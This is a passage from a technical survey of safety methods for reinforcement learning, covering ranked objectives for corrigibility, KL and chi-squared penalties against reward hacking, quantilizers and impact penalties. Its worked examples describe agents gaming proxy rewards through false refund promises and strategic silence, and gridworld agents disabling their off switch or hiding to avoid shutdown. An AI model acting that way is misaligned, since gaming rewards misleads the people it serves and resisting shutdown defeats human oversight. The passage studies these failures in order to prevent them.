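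If the tolerance is too large, the final policy's loss on the top objective is at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ sets how much each later step counts. With τ = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the robot could do up to 0.5 more harm over a run than the safest policy. The guarantee applies only to the final policy and doesn't limit the harm the agent does while learning.

Another family of algorithms adjusts the policy directly, using Lagrange multipliers to keep safety within a tolerance of the best level found while improving the task reward. Unlike a constrained problem, this doesn't require the designer to set a budget before knowing how safe a policy can be. These algorithms have the same guarantees as the methods they build on, which may ensure only a local optimum.

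Skalse and colleagues tested both families in three simulated environments. In one, an agent crossed a grid with unsafe squares and had a 10% chance of moving in a random direction at each step. The algorithm based on action values was the safest but earned no reward, as one might expect if every route to the goal carries some risk. The two that directly adjusted the policy earned the most reward and were about as safe as most of the rival methods.

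At a simulated traffic junction, every algorithm caused about as many collisions as an agent acting at random, but learned to collect more reward. Skalse and colleagues say that their algorithms "fail gracefully" when the top objective is too difficult. This is a doubtful advantage for a safety limit, because the car gets better at reaching its destination without getting better at avoiding collisions.

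### Ranked values for an agent that accepts shutdown

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, applies ranked objectives to corrigibility, which means accepting correction and shutdown by humans. In the simplest version, an assistant can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human to approve it or switch the assistant off. Its objective is a weighted sum of five scores. The weights below are one set that meets Nayebi's conditions, if the task score lies between −1 and 1 and any impact at all scores −1:

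| Value | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting, otherwise −1 | 7 |
| Access to the off switch | 0 if unchanged, down to −1 | 5 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every statement is true, otherwise −1 | 4 |
| Low impact | 0 if other options stay open, down to −1 | 3 |
| Task | −1 to 1 | 1 |

Waiting leaves the off switch alone, so even in the worst case it scores 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1. The best possible score for acting without approval is −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, so the assistant always waits. Although Nayebi describes the ranking as lexicographic, the objective is an ordinary sum with finite weights. The ranking holds because the task score has a maximum and impact cannot be arbitrarily small. If the smallest impact scored −0.01 instead of −1, the weight on low impact would have to exceed 200.

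The result for deference avoids the problem of risk because the assistant can always choose to wait and knows for certain when it is waiting. It can't be as certain that a statement is true, because it can't observe the whole state of the world. Suppose it is 99.9% sure of a statement. If the human hears the statement, they will approve a task worth 1, and otherwise they will switch the assistant off, which is worth 0. The risk of a falsehood lowers the expected score by only 0.1% × 2 × 4 = 0.008, so the assistant makes the statement. Nayebi claims that the best policy never says anything false, but the proof replaces only the false statements, which the assistant can't identify.

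Nayebi also allows for errors in the learned scores and in the assistant's planning. The probability of a failure is at most *C* times the sum of the planning error and four times the scoring error, where *C* depends on the gaps between the weights. For the weights above, *C* is about 2.3. Even with perfect planning, guaranteeing a failure probability of at most 1% requires the total score, which ranges from −20 to 12, to be accurate to about 0.001. The score must be this accurate for every possible history, not just on average.

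The guarantee is much harder to obtain over many steps, because later rewards can outweigh a violation now. Nayebi finds that raising one weight at a time can prevent this only if γ is below 1/2, or below 1/3 for the weight on low impact. But the weights must stay in order, so raising the weight on low impact eventually forces up the three above it, which makes later rewards larger. All the conditions can hold together only if γ is below 1/11, so that an event two steps away counts for less than 1% as much as one now. For larger values of γ, Nayebi suggests limiting the size of the rewards, but does not work out weights that would then meet the conditions. Longer runs also need greater accuracy. With γ = 0.09, the bound on the probability of failure over five steps includes a factor of about 17,000.

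An assistant that defers perfectly can still do harm if the human approves a bad action. In Nayebi's example, the task is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and the human approves everything. The result that the assistant does some good on balance therefore depends on the assumptions that the human switches the assistant off whenever the action looks worse than shutdown, and that shutdown does no harm on average.

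## Penalties for straying from a reference policy

Budgets, penalties on particular costs and ranked values all require someone to specify the cost. Nayebi's assistant can rank low impact above its task only because a designer has decided how to score impact. A penalty for departing from a reference policy does not require this, but it protects against unlisted costs only if seriously harmful policies are far from the reference. Much of the research on the method is about how to define that distance.

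### How the penalty changes a policy

For a language model, the reference π₀ is usually the same model before reinforcement learning. If π(*x*) is the probability that the new policy gives a reply *x*, the KL divergence described earlier can be written as:

*D*(π, π₀) = Σ π(*x*) · log(π(*x*)/π₀(*x*))

The sum runs over all replies. A model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the divergence for whole replies is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over replies.

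With *R*(*x*) as the reward for a reply, the reference form of the objective becomes:

maximise Σ π(*x*) · *R*(*x*) − β · *D*(π, π₀)

When a reply becomes slightly more likely, this objective changes at the rate *R*(*x*) − β · log(π(*x*)/π₀(*x*)) − β. At the best policy the rate must be the same for every reply, since otherwise moving probability from a reply with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would raise the objective. The logarithm must therefore equal *R*(*x*)/β plus a constant, which gives:

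π(*x*) = π₀(*x*) · e^(*R*(*x*)/β) / *Z*

*Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Statisticians call this reweighting an exponential tilt. If one reply scores 1 point higher than another, the tilt multiplies its probability relative to the other by e^(1/β), which is 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A reply that the reference policy never gives keeps a probability of zero.

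Suppose a shop's assistant normally gives an ordinary reply 90% of the time and a good one 9.99% of the time. In the remaining 0.01% of cases it promises a refund that the shop won't pay. The reward model learned from customers' ratings, so it scores these replies 0, 1 and 5. Their true values are 0, 1 and −5.

| β | Ordinary | Good | False promise | Divergence (nats) | Average reward | Average true value |
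|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference only | 90% | 9.99% | 0.01% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 84.4% | 15.5% | 0.11% | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 75.9% | 22.9% | 1.25% | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 23.4% | 19.2% | 57.3% | 4.77 | 3.06 | −2.68 |

A weak tilt helps because good replies start out much more common than false promises. But halving β from 1 to 0.5 makes the false promise the most common reply.

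According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target. This resembles the multiplier updates described earlier, with the divergence as the measured cost.

### From standard practice to an optional extra

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the same rise and fall in trained models. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes their experiment, which used one reward function to stand for the true reward and a simpler one as a proxy. The two were very similar on the reference model's own output. As training on the proxy moved the policy away from the reference, the true reward first rose and then fell, roughly along a parabola.

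The KL penalty was then a routine part of training language models on human preferences. It has become less central in training models for mathematical reasoning, where a program can check the answer. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *ARMOR* that DAPO, a prominent training method, drops the penalty, and that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used a coefficient of only 0.001.

Their own experiment suggests that restoring the penalty would not solve the problems of such training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its score on AIME24, a set of competition problems, peaked. They then continued training with the peak model as the reference. Without a penalty, the score fell immediately. Coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the fall, and a coefficient of 1 prevented it by stopping the model from improving. The model was settling on methods that worked for the training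 problems but failed on new ones. It wasn't exploiting a faulty measure, because the reward was for correct answers.

Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to an asymmetry in the KL divergence. The penalty discourages a policy from giving replies that are rare under the reference, but not from dropping common ones. If the reference uses eight methods equally often, a policy that keeps just one incurs a penalty of only log 8, or about 2.1 nats. They removed the penalty and added a correct answer from the reference model to each group of answers the policy learns from, which prevented the decline in their tests.

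### Rare replies with enormous rewards

A KL penalty can also fail to limit reward errors, even when the divergence is almost zero. Kwa and colleagues write the reward as the true utility *V* plus an error *X*. Their main result applies when the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a reward above *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *t*. If these rewards also have a finite average, then for any target, however high, and any divergence limit, however small, some policy has an average reward above the target and a divergence below the limit.

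For example, suppose the reference earns a reward above *t* with probability 1/*t*². A new policy raises this probability to 10/*t* but keeps the relative probabilities of outcomes within the tail, and of those outside it, the same. Every reward in the tail is more than *t*, so the change raises the average reward by at least about 10. For large *t*, the divergence is close to (10/*t*) · (log(10*t*) − 1).

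| *t* | Chance of a reward above *t*, reference | Same chance, new policy | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 |

The gain stays the same because the rewards grow as fast as their probability falls, but the divergence shrinks because it depends on that probability and only logarithmically on how much the policy has raised it. The divergence doesn't shrink this way if the reference has a light tail. If the reference's chance of a reward above *t* were e^(−*t*), raising it to 10/*t* would add about 10 nats to the divergence at both *t* = 10,000 and *t* = 1,000,000.

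If the true utility *V* has light tails, a policy this close to the reference can't have a much higher average utility. The reward then rises sharply while the utility barely changes. The paper calls this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The name overstates the result, which is only that the optimised policy is no more useful than the reference. But a policy this close to the reference can also do harm. If every reply that earns more than 10,000 also does 10,000 units of damage, the policy in the second row adds 10 to the expected damage with a divergence of 0.01 nats.

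The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow during training, which might allow some real improvement. A designer can also rule out the problem by capping the reward, but this is risky when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. If a trading program's gains and losses are capped, for example, a large loss beyond the cap is penalised no less than a ruinous one.

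They also prove that the expected utility of the best policy grows without limit as β falls towards zero if *V* and *X* are independent and light-tailed, *V* has no upper limit, and the combined reward has a continuous distribution. For example, if *V* and *X* are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a β of 0.5 raises the average of each by 2, so half of the gain in reward is a gain in utility.

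Independence is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues describe a reward that misjudges only replies of middling quality, with errors that average zero at every level of quality. The highest scores then go to middling replies that the reward greatly overrates, so selecting for still higher scores doesn't lead to excellent replies. The shop's assistant has the same kind of problem. Its rewards never exceed 5, so they have no heavy tail, but the largest error is on the worst reply.

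To see which case applies in practice, they tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on the small model Pythia 1.4B. The Pythia-based model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences were roughly bell-shaped, as were Starling's scores for 16,000 texts by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for random sequences were ambiguous. They then ran an automated search for text that Starling scored unusually highly. The best sequence it found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of divergence from the reference policy, for little reward.

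These tests suggest light tails, but the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and two small open models are weak evidence about the reward models that companies use now. If tails were light and errors were independent of quality, the decline that Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed would not have happened. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

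### Staying close to an imitation

So far the reference has been a policy whose costs are tolerable. In practice it is often a model trained to predict what people write, and a designer may trust the people more than the model. Cohen and colleagues point out that a policy that stays close to an imitator may not stay close to the person it imitates.

Suppose a careful administrator never deletes a customer's records, but a model of the administrator gives deletion a probability of 1%. The divergence from administrator to model is only 0.01 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. A trained policy that deletes records 10% of the time has a divergence of 0.14 nats from the model but an infinite divergence from the administrator, who never deletes them.

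A better imitator would reduce the 1%. But in new situations, even an ideal one must assign some probability to behaviour it has never seen. Their main theorem builds on this, and concerns an imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the trusted person acts. The imitator gives each hypothesis a starting weight that halves with every extra bit in the program needed to state it, then updates the weights on the evidence.

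Let *E* be a kind of event that has never happened before, let *U* be the utility the optimiser maximises, and let *v* be any value below the best one achievable. When *E* happens, some policy has an expected utility above *v*, and its divergence from the imitator over the whole remaining run is at most about:

*K*(*U*) + *K*(*E*) + *K*(*v* · *h*) + *d* bits

*K* is the length of the shortest program that computes something, *h* is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and *d* is a small constant. The proof works roughly as follows:

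1. Take any hypothesis about the trusted person. A second hypothesis agrees with it until *E* happens and predicts near-perfect pursuit of *U* afterwards.
2. Since *E* has never happened, both hypotheses fit the evidence equally well.
3. Stating the second takes only a few more bits, enough to describe *U*, *E* and the search for a policy. If it takes 20 more bits, its weight is at least 2⁻²⁰ of the first one's, or about one in a million.
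4. The imitator therefore gives a chance of about one in a million to the switch. A policy that makes the switch for certain pays at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats, and pays it only once.

The bound has no term for how much data the imitator has seen. With more data, the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred can become more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A designer who doubles the data therefore can't safely allow much more divergence. The result matters for safety if near-perfect pursuit of the written objective is dangerous, as Cohen and colleagues assume. Because the result describes an ideal reasoner that no computer can run, they looked for a similar effect in a real model.

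In one experiment, the language model Mixtral played a student, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher. Mixtral was also the agent's reference policy. The agent's reward was higher when another model judged the student's replies to be more positive. A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune, because the agent either found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty or never started learning. The researchers instead built a policy whose divergence from the reference over the whole conversation could not exceed a set limit.

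With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, earning half the maximum reward. The first few silences used most of the teacher's budget. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence, so continuing used little more. With 10 nats, the teacher did this only some of the time. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations, it preferred the untrained model to the 10-nat teacher in 85% of cases and to the 20-nat teacher in 89%.

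A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a behaviour that the reference policy produces about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 answers a student's worries with repeated silence, so the agent was probably further from real teachers than from the model of them. Longer conversations with the same total divergence budget had at least as high a share of silent turns, although the divergence per token was lower, so developers should look at the total. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment supports only part of the theory. The theorem concerns behaviour that is simple to describe because it maximises the reward, whereas silence is a simple behaviour that happened to earn a high reward.

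A more cautious imitator has been proposed, which keeps every hypothesis that is plausible enough given the evidence and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose that under one hypothesis the administrator would issue a refund with probability 60% and consult a manager with probability 40%, while under another the probabilities are 80% and 20%. The imitator gives the refund 60% and the manager 20%, and asks a human for help in the remaining 20% of cases. If any plausible hypothesis gives deleting records a probability of zero, the imitator does too.

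If the correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted person does. Every ratio in the divergence is then at least as large as it would be for the person, so a limit on divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the person. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator at a useful scale. A human must also be available to help, though requests for help become rarer over time. A policy confined to what people might do may also never perform much better than they do.

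### Rewards that track the truth only near the reference

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) ask when staying near a reference policy is effective. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward in the situations the reference policy encounters. Elsewhere the two may differ by any amount. They define reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The shop's reward model is a correlated proxy, with a correlation of 0.95 with the true value under the reference policy, and optimising it still leads to disaster when β is 0.5.

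They change the usual penalty in two ways. The first is to compare policies by their occupancy measures instead of by the actions they choose in each state. A policy's occupancy measure, which also appeared in the proof about constrained agents, is the share of time it spends taking each action in each state. In one of their simulations, a policy gives insulin to a diabetic patient. If it gives slightly less than the reference policy each time, its actions stay close to the reference, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy detects this drift. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two comparisons are equivalent.

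The second change is to replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π, π₀) = average of (π/π₀ − 1), over what the new policy does

χ² penalises rare behaviour much more than the KL divergence does, because it averages the ratio π/π₀ rather than the ratio's logarithm. In the heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as *t* grows, but χ² stays near 100 in all three rows. If the rewards had a finite variance, χ² would grow without limit.

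If all gains are in standard deviations under the reference, the main result is:

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) · (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) · χ²))

The proof splits the proxy into *r* times the true reward and a remainder with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²). Moving from the reference to a new policy changes the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². This limits how much of the proxy gain can come from the remainder, and the rest must come from an increase in the true reward.

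For the shop with β = 1, the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.065 in the original units, and the actual gain is 0.067. With β = 0.5, it guarantees only that the loss won't exceed about 2.9. The formula isn't useful when the correlation is weak. With *r* = 0.4, it guarantees a true gain only if the proxy gain exceeds 0.92 times √χ², and no policy can achieve a proxy gain above √χ². Laidlaw and colleagues therefore don't promise that an improvement exists. They also assume that the new policy only enters situations that the reference policy can encounter.

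They tested the idea in four realistic settings, three of which have proxies that leave out a global cost:

- **Traffic.** A few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The proxy rewards average speed, so the cars block a slip road to keep the motorway clear, and drivers on the slip road wait indefinitely. The true reward counts everyone's travel time.
- **Pandemic.** A policy sets lockdown rules, and the proxy omits their political cost.
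- **Glucose.** The insulin policy's proxy gives priority to saving money on insulin, while the true reward measures the patient's health.
- **Chatbot.** A small reward model is the proxy for a larger one.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty coefficient for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot |
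|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | Not tested |

Any of these penalties prevents the collapse caused by optimising the proxy alone. The choice of penalty matters most for glucose, where penalising actions brings no improvement over the reference, while penalising occupancy closes most of the gap to training on the true reward. For the chatbot, the difference between the two penalties is smaller than the spread between runs with the KL penalty. For the pandemic, the best result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on the states the policy visited, but every penalty left most of the possible gain unrealised. If the reference never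 handles the political cost well, the policy can't learn to do so by staying near it.

Choosing the best coefficient for each method required the true reward, which a designer normally can't measure. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, raise this objection and propose a different approach. They consider every possible true reward that has correlation *r* with the proxy, and look for the policy that does best under the least favourable one. In the same units, this policy maximises:

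*r* · (proxy gain) − √(1 − *r*²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

Subtracting the squared proxy gain from χ² makes the guarantee tighter, because the part of the divergence that raised the proxy can't also hide an error. For the shop with β = 1, the new formula guarantees a gain of 0.067, exactly the gain that occurs.

In tests on the same four settings and a small grid world, their policies had competitive true rewards and better worst-case returns than the earlier method, as expected from optimising for the worst case. A more practical finding is that the earlier method had undertrained the network that estimates χ² by learning to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, so its policies still entered situations the reference never met. Training that network more, with no other change, made those policies more robust.

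Liu and colleagues still have to choose *r* without knowing the real correlation. For each environment, they picked the *r* that gave the best worst-case return, from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose, but they acknowledge that it is hard to say which worst case is meaningful. They also tried a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of features the designer has listed. It did worse when the true reward included an unlisted feature, while the general version's performance barely dropped.

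### Sampling from the best tenth

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits departures from the reference policy without a divergence penalty. The designer chooses a fraction *q*, such as one tenth. The agent ranks the reference policy's actions by their proxy scores, keeps the highest-scoring actions that together make up a fraction *q* of the policy's probability, and picks one at random in proportion to the policy's probabilities.

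No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the reference. If *C*(*x*) is any cost that is never negative, then:

Σ π(*x*) · *C*(*x*) ≤ Σ (π₀(*x*)/*q*) · *C*(*x*) = (1/*q*) · (expected cost under the reference)

Sampling from the top tenth therefore multiplies the expected cost by at most ten. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know what the cost is, and however inaccurately the proxy reflects it.

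A KL budget protects against rare disasters much less than a quantilizer does. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 has a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.3 nats, from the reference policy. If the reference causes a disaster once in a million decisions, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 100,000. But another policy with the same divergence could cause the disaster in a fifth of all decisions.

In the shop, false promises and good replies make up exactly the top tenth. The quantilizer therefore gives good replies 99.9% of the time and false promises 0.1% of the time, for an average true value of 0.99, while no KL coefficient gives an average above about 0.17. The example favours the quantilizer because its cutoff falls exactly where the good replies end. With *q* = 0.0001, it would make only false promises.

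The bound also depends on how safe the reference is. If the reference has a 5% chance of disaster, a factor of ten only limits the agent's chance to 50%. If the reference is an imitator, the bound applies to the imitator's costs, not to those of the person it imitates. The factor can also grow over time. An agent that quantilizes each of three successive decisions can make a particular sequence of actions, including a harmful one, 1,000 times as likely as under the reference. To keep the factor at ten, the agent has to rank and sample whole plans, but a good plan for a long task may be too rare under the reference for the agent to find.

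### How hard to optimise

Each of these methods has a setting (β, a budget in nats or the fraction *q*) that controls how far the optimiser may stray from the reference policy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, some setting does better than not optimising at all. Their reference is a random choice among the policies that do best, on average, without any information about the environment or the true reward. The optimiser maximises λ times the proxy minus the KL divergence from this reference, so λ, which they call optimisation pressure, is 1/β.

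Suppose the designer can convey at most *K* bits of information about the true reward. However small *K* is, there is a proxy within that limit and a positive λ for which the expected true reward is higher than the reference's. This requires only that the sets of policies and outcomes are finite and that some of the policies in the reference have a chance of turning out better than others. They call this "Goldilocks' Law", and contrast it with their separate result that a proxy needs a prohibitive amount of information to be safe under a fully capable optimiser.

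As λ rises from zero, the average true value initially changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the proxy and the true value under the reference policy. A little pressure therefore helps whenever the two are positively correlated under that policy, as Laidlaw and colleagues assume. In the shop, the average true value rises from 0.10 to a peak of about 0.17 when β is near 1.15, then falls.

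The theorem guarantees only that some suitable proxy exists, which may not be the one the designer has. It doesn't specify how large the improvement is or how to find the right λ. The shop could find its peak by measuring the true value at several settings, but if it could do that, it would have little need for the proxy. It can measure only the average reward, which keeps rising from 0.10 to 3.06 as the true value passes its peak and collapses.

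## Penalties for changing the world too much

A penalty for straying from a reference policy is only useful if there is a policy worth staying near. An impact penalty instead penalises the agent for whatever it changes beyond its task. Designers hope this one term can replace an endless list of forbidden harms. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call avoiding these extra changes the "do nothing else" part of an instruction, and warn that it is hard to formalise.

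### An AI that might never have been switched on

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, set out the idea in detail. A very powerful AI told to filter spam from an email account could do so by shutting down the internet. The designer could forbid this, but a more powerful AI has more ways to cause harm, so the list of prohibitions has to grow with its power. They proposed this objective instead:

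maximise *u* − μ · *R*

Here *u* is the task score, *R* measures the AI's impact on the world, and μ (mu) is the penalty coefficient. The task score has a maximum that the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty. The penalty has no maximum, so success at the task cannot offset unlimited impact.

The baseline is the world in which the AI was never switched on. To give that world some probability, the designers send the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then compares its forecasts for a world where the signal arrived and one where it didn't.

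Those two worlds would differ in the position of almost every particle, so Armstrong and Levinstein describe each world with millions or billions of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. In one version, *R* is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of these variables' values. The variables don't have to matter in themselves, because the hope is that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them.

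Comparing probabilities also keeps the penalty small for accidents the AI couldn't foresee. Suppose it serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and the voter then happens to swing a close election. The change is large, but the penalty is small because the AI's forecast of the election hardly depended on the breakfast.

### A baseline and a measure

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the design of an impact penalty into two choices: the baseline state, and the measure of how far the current state deviates from it. They compared three baselines:

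- The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action.

The simplest measure is whether the agent can still return to the baseline. But this gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. In one simulated grid, a box blocked the agent's path, and pushing it in either direction was irreversible. The agent took the shorter route and jammed the box into a corner, because the safer push received the same penalty.

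Relative reachability instead counts how many states the agent can no longer reach:

penalty = (1/*N*) · Σ max(0, *V*ₓ(baseline) − *V*ₓ(current))

The sum runs over all *N* possible states *x*. In the simplest version, *V*ₓ is 1 if the agent can reach *x* and 0 if it can't. In the discounted version, *V*ₓ is smaller the more steps the agent needs to reach *x*.

Suppose a world contains only two vases, which the agent can break but not repair. The world has four states, because each vase is either intact or broken.

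| Agent breaks | States it can still reach | Penalty for losing the baseline | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| One vase | 2 | 1 | ½ |
| Both vases | 1 | 1 | ¾ |

Relative reachability penalises breaking two vases more than breaking one, but each further broken vase halves the number of reachable states, so the penalty for breaking *k* vases is 1 − 1/2ᵏ. In a room of 100 vases, the penalty for breaking ten is 0.999, and breaking the other ninety adds less than 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value most, which would change these figures but requires someone to supply the weights.

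Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure what the agent could achieve instead of which states it could reach. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions. The agent doesn't pursue these rewards, but it estimates how much of each it could collect. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the most it could collect of reward *i* by taking action *a* in state *s* and then doing its best for *i*. The penalty and the agent's reward are:

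penalty = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing)|

reward = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ · penalty/scale

*R* is now the task reward, and the scale is the sum of the values *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing). Turner and colleagues call the method attainable utility preservation, or AUP.

For example, a world might have one vase and two auxiliary rewards. The first reward is 1 on every step the vase is intact, and the second is 1 on every step it is broken. Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before.

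| Auxiliary reward | Value after doing nothing | Value after breaking the vase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase intact | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Vase broken | 9 | 10 | 1 |

The second value is still 9 after doing nothing, because the agent could break the vase one step later. The penalty is 11 and the scale is 19. With λ = 0.67, Turner and colleagues' usual setting, breaking the vase reduces the agent's reward by about 0.39, so the agent breaks it only if doing so gains more than that in task reward.

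Turner and colleagues drew their auxiliary rewards at random, arguing that the ability to achieve one goal is often correlated with the ability to achieve others. For instance, a factory machine can make many kinds of product, so breaking it interferes with many goals, probably including the one the designers should have specified.

AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from hiding to avoid shutdown, because hiding increases what the agent can achieve compared with doing nothing and being switched off.

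### The sushi and the rescued vase

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines with two conveyor belts. The first carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry diner. The agent's task is to reach a certain square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. With the starting state as the baseline, an eaten dish counts as an irreversible change, so the agent takes the sushi off the belt before the diner can eat it. Both inaction baselines prevent this, because the diner would have eaten the sushi even if the agent had done nothing.

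The choice of measure matters here too. If the penalty depends only on whether the agent can return to the starting state, the agent leaves the sushi alone most of the time, but only by accident. The starting state is out of reach whatever the agent does, so the penalty is always at its maximum and doesn't influence the agent's choices.

The second belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Under the inaction baseline, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase is a deviation, and the objective may penalise the agent for it at every step. Suppose the penalty is 2 points a step, with 18 steps to go. Leaving the vase safe gives 50 − 36 = 14 points, while putting it straight back gives about 48. The agent therefore rescues the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting.

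Some measures avoid offsetting even with the inaction baseline. If the penalty counts only irreversible losses, taking the vase off the belt incurs no penalty, because the agent could always put it back. The agent therefore can't reduce its penalty by actually putting the vase back.

Stepwise inaction solves both cases. It penalises the agent at most once for taking the vase off the belt. After that, the vase would stay safe if the agent did nothing, so leaving it alone adds no penalty.

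### Delayed effects and the open door

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact immediately afterwards. By the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had skipped its latest action, so the agent is never penalised for the breakage.

The remedy is to simulate doing nothing from both the current state and the baseline, then compare the two futures. Krakovna and colleagues average the difference over all future steps, with less weight on later ones. If the penalty for breaking a vase immediately is ½ and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the penalty for putting the vase on a conveyor belt where it will break in two steps is 0.9² × ½, or about 0.41.

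Turner and colleagues give an example with an off switch. Suppose the only auxiliary reward function gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on, and each step counts 0.996 times as much as the last. The agent will shut down in two steps unless it disables the switch. Disabling it now has a value of 250, but doing nothing now has a value of 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step, so the penalty is only 1. If the agent instead simulates doing nothing until after the deadline, the penalty is the difference between about 250 and zero.

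These simulations have their own problems. Lindner and colleagues note that a robot that jumps and then does nothing can't prepare for its landing, so the simulated outcome may be worse than the real one. Doing nothing can also be a dangerous default. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a better default, but such defaults are hard to define without reference to a particular task.

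Some offsetting is also desirable. In a case that Lindner and colleagues discuss, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Stepwise inaction with simulation penalises the agent for the vase when it opens the door, but doesn't remove the penalty if the agent then closes the door. With AUP, closing the door could even add to the penalty, because it changes what would otherwise happen to the vase. The ordinary inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door, but also a reason to put the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt.

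Lindner and colleagues conclude that a good baseline would let the agent undo what it did to reach its goal, such as opening the door, but not the results the task was meant to achieve, such as saving the vase. One proposal is to use the inaction baseline and keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays completed. They object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also outweigh the penalties for other side effects, that many tasks have no completed state, and that the agent would gain by avoiding shutdown. They suggest using a causal model to identify the effects of reaching the goal, and protecting only those effects from offsetting. They leave open how to extend this to tasks without a single goal state.

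### Gridworld results

Turner and colleagues compared several designs in five small grids. The agent could fail by pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to someone.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
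| AUP, stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
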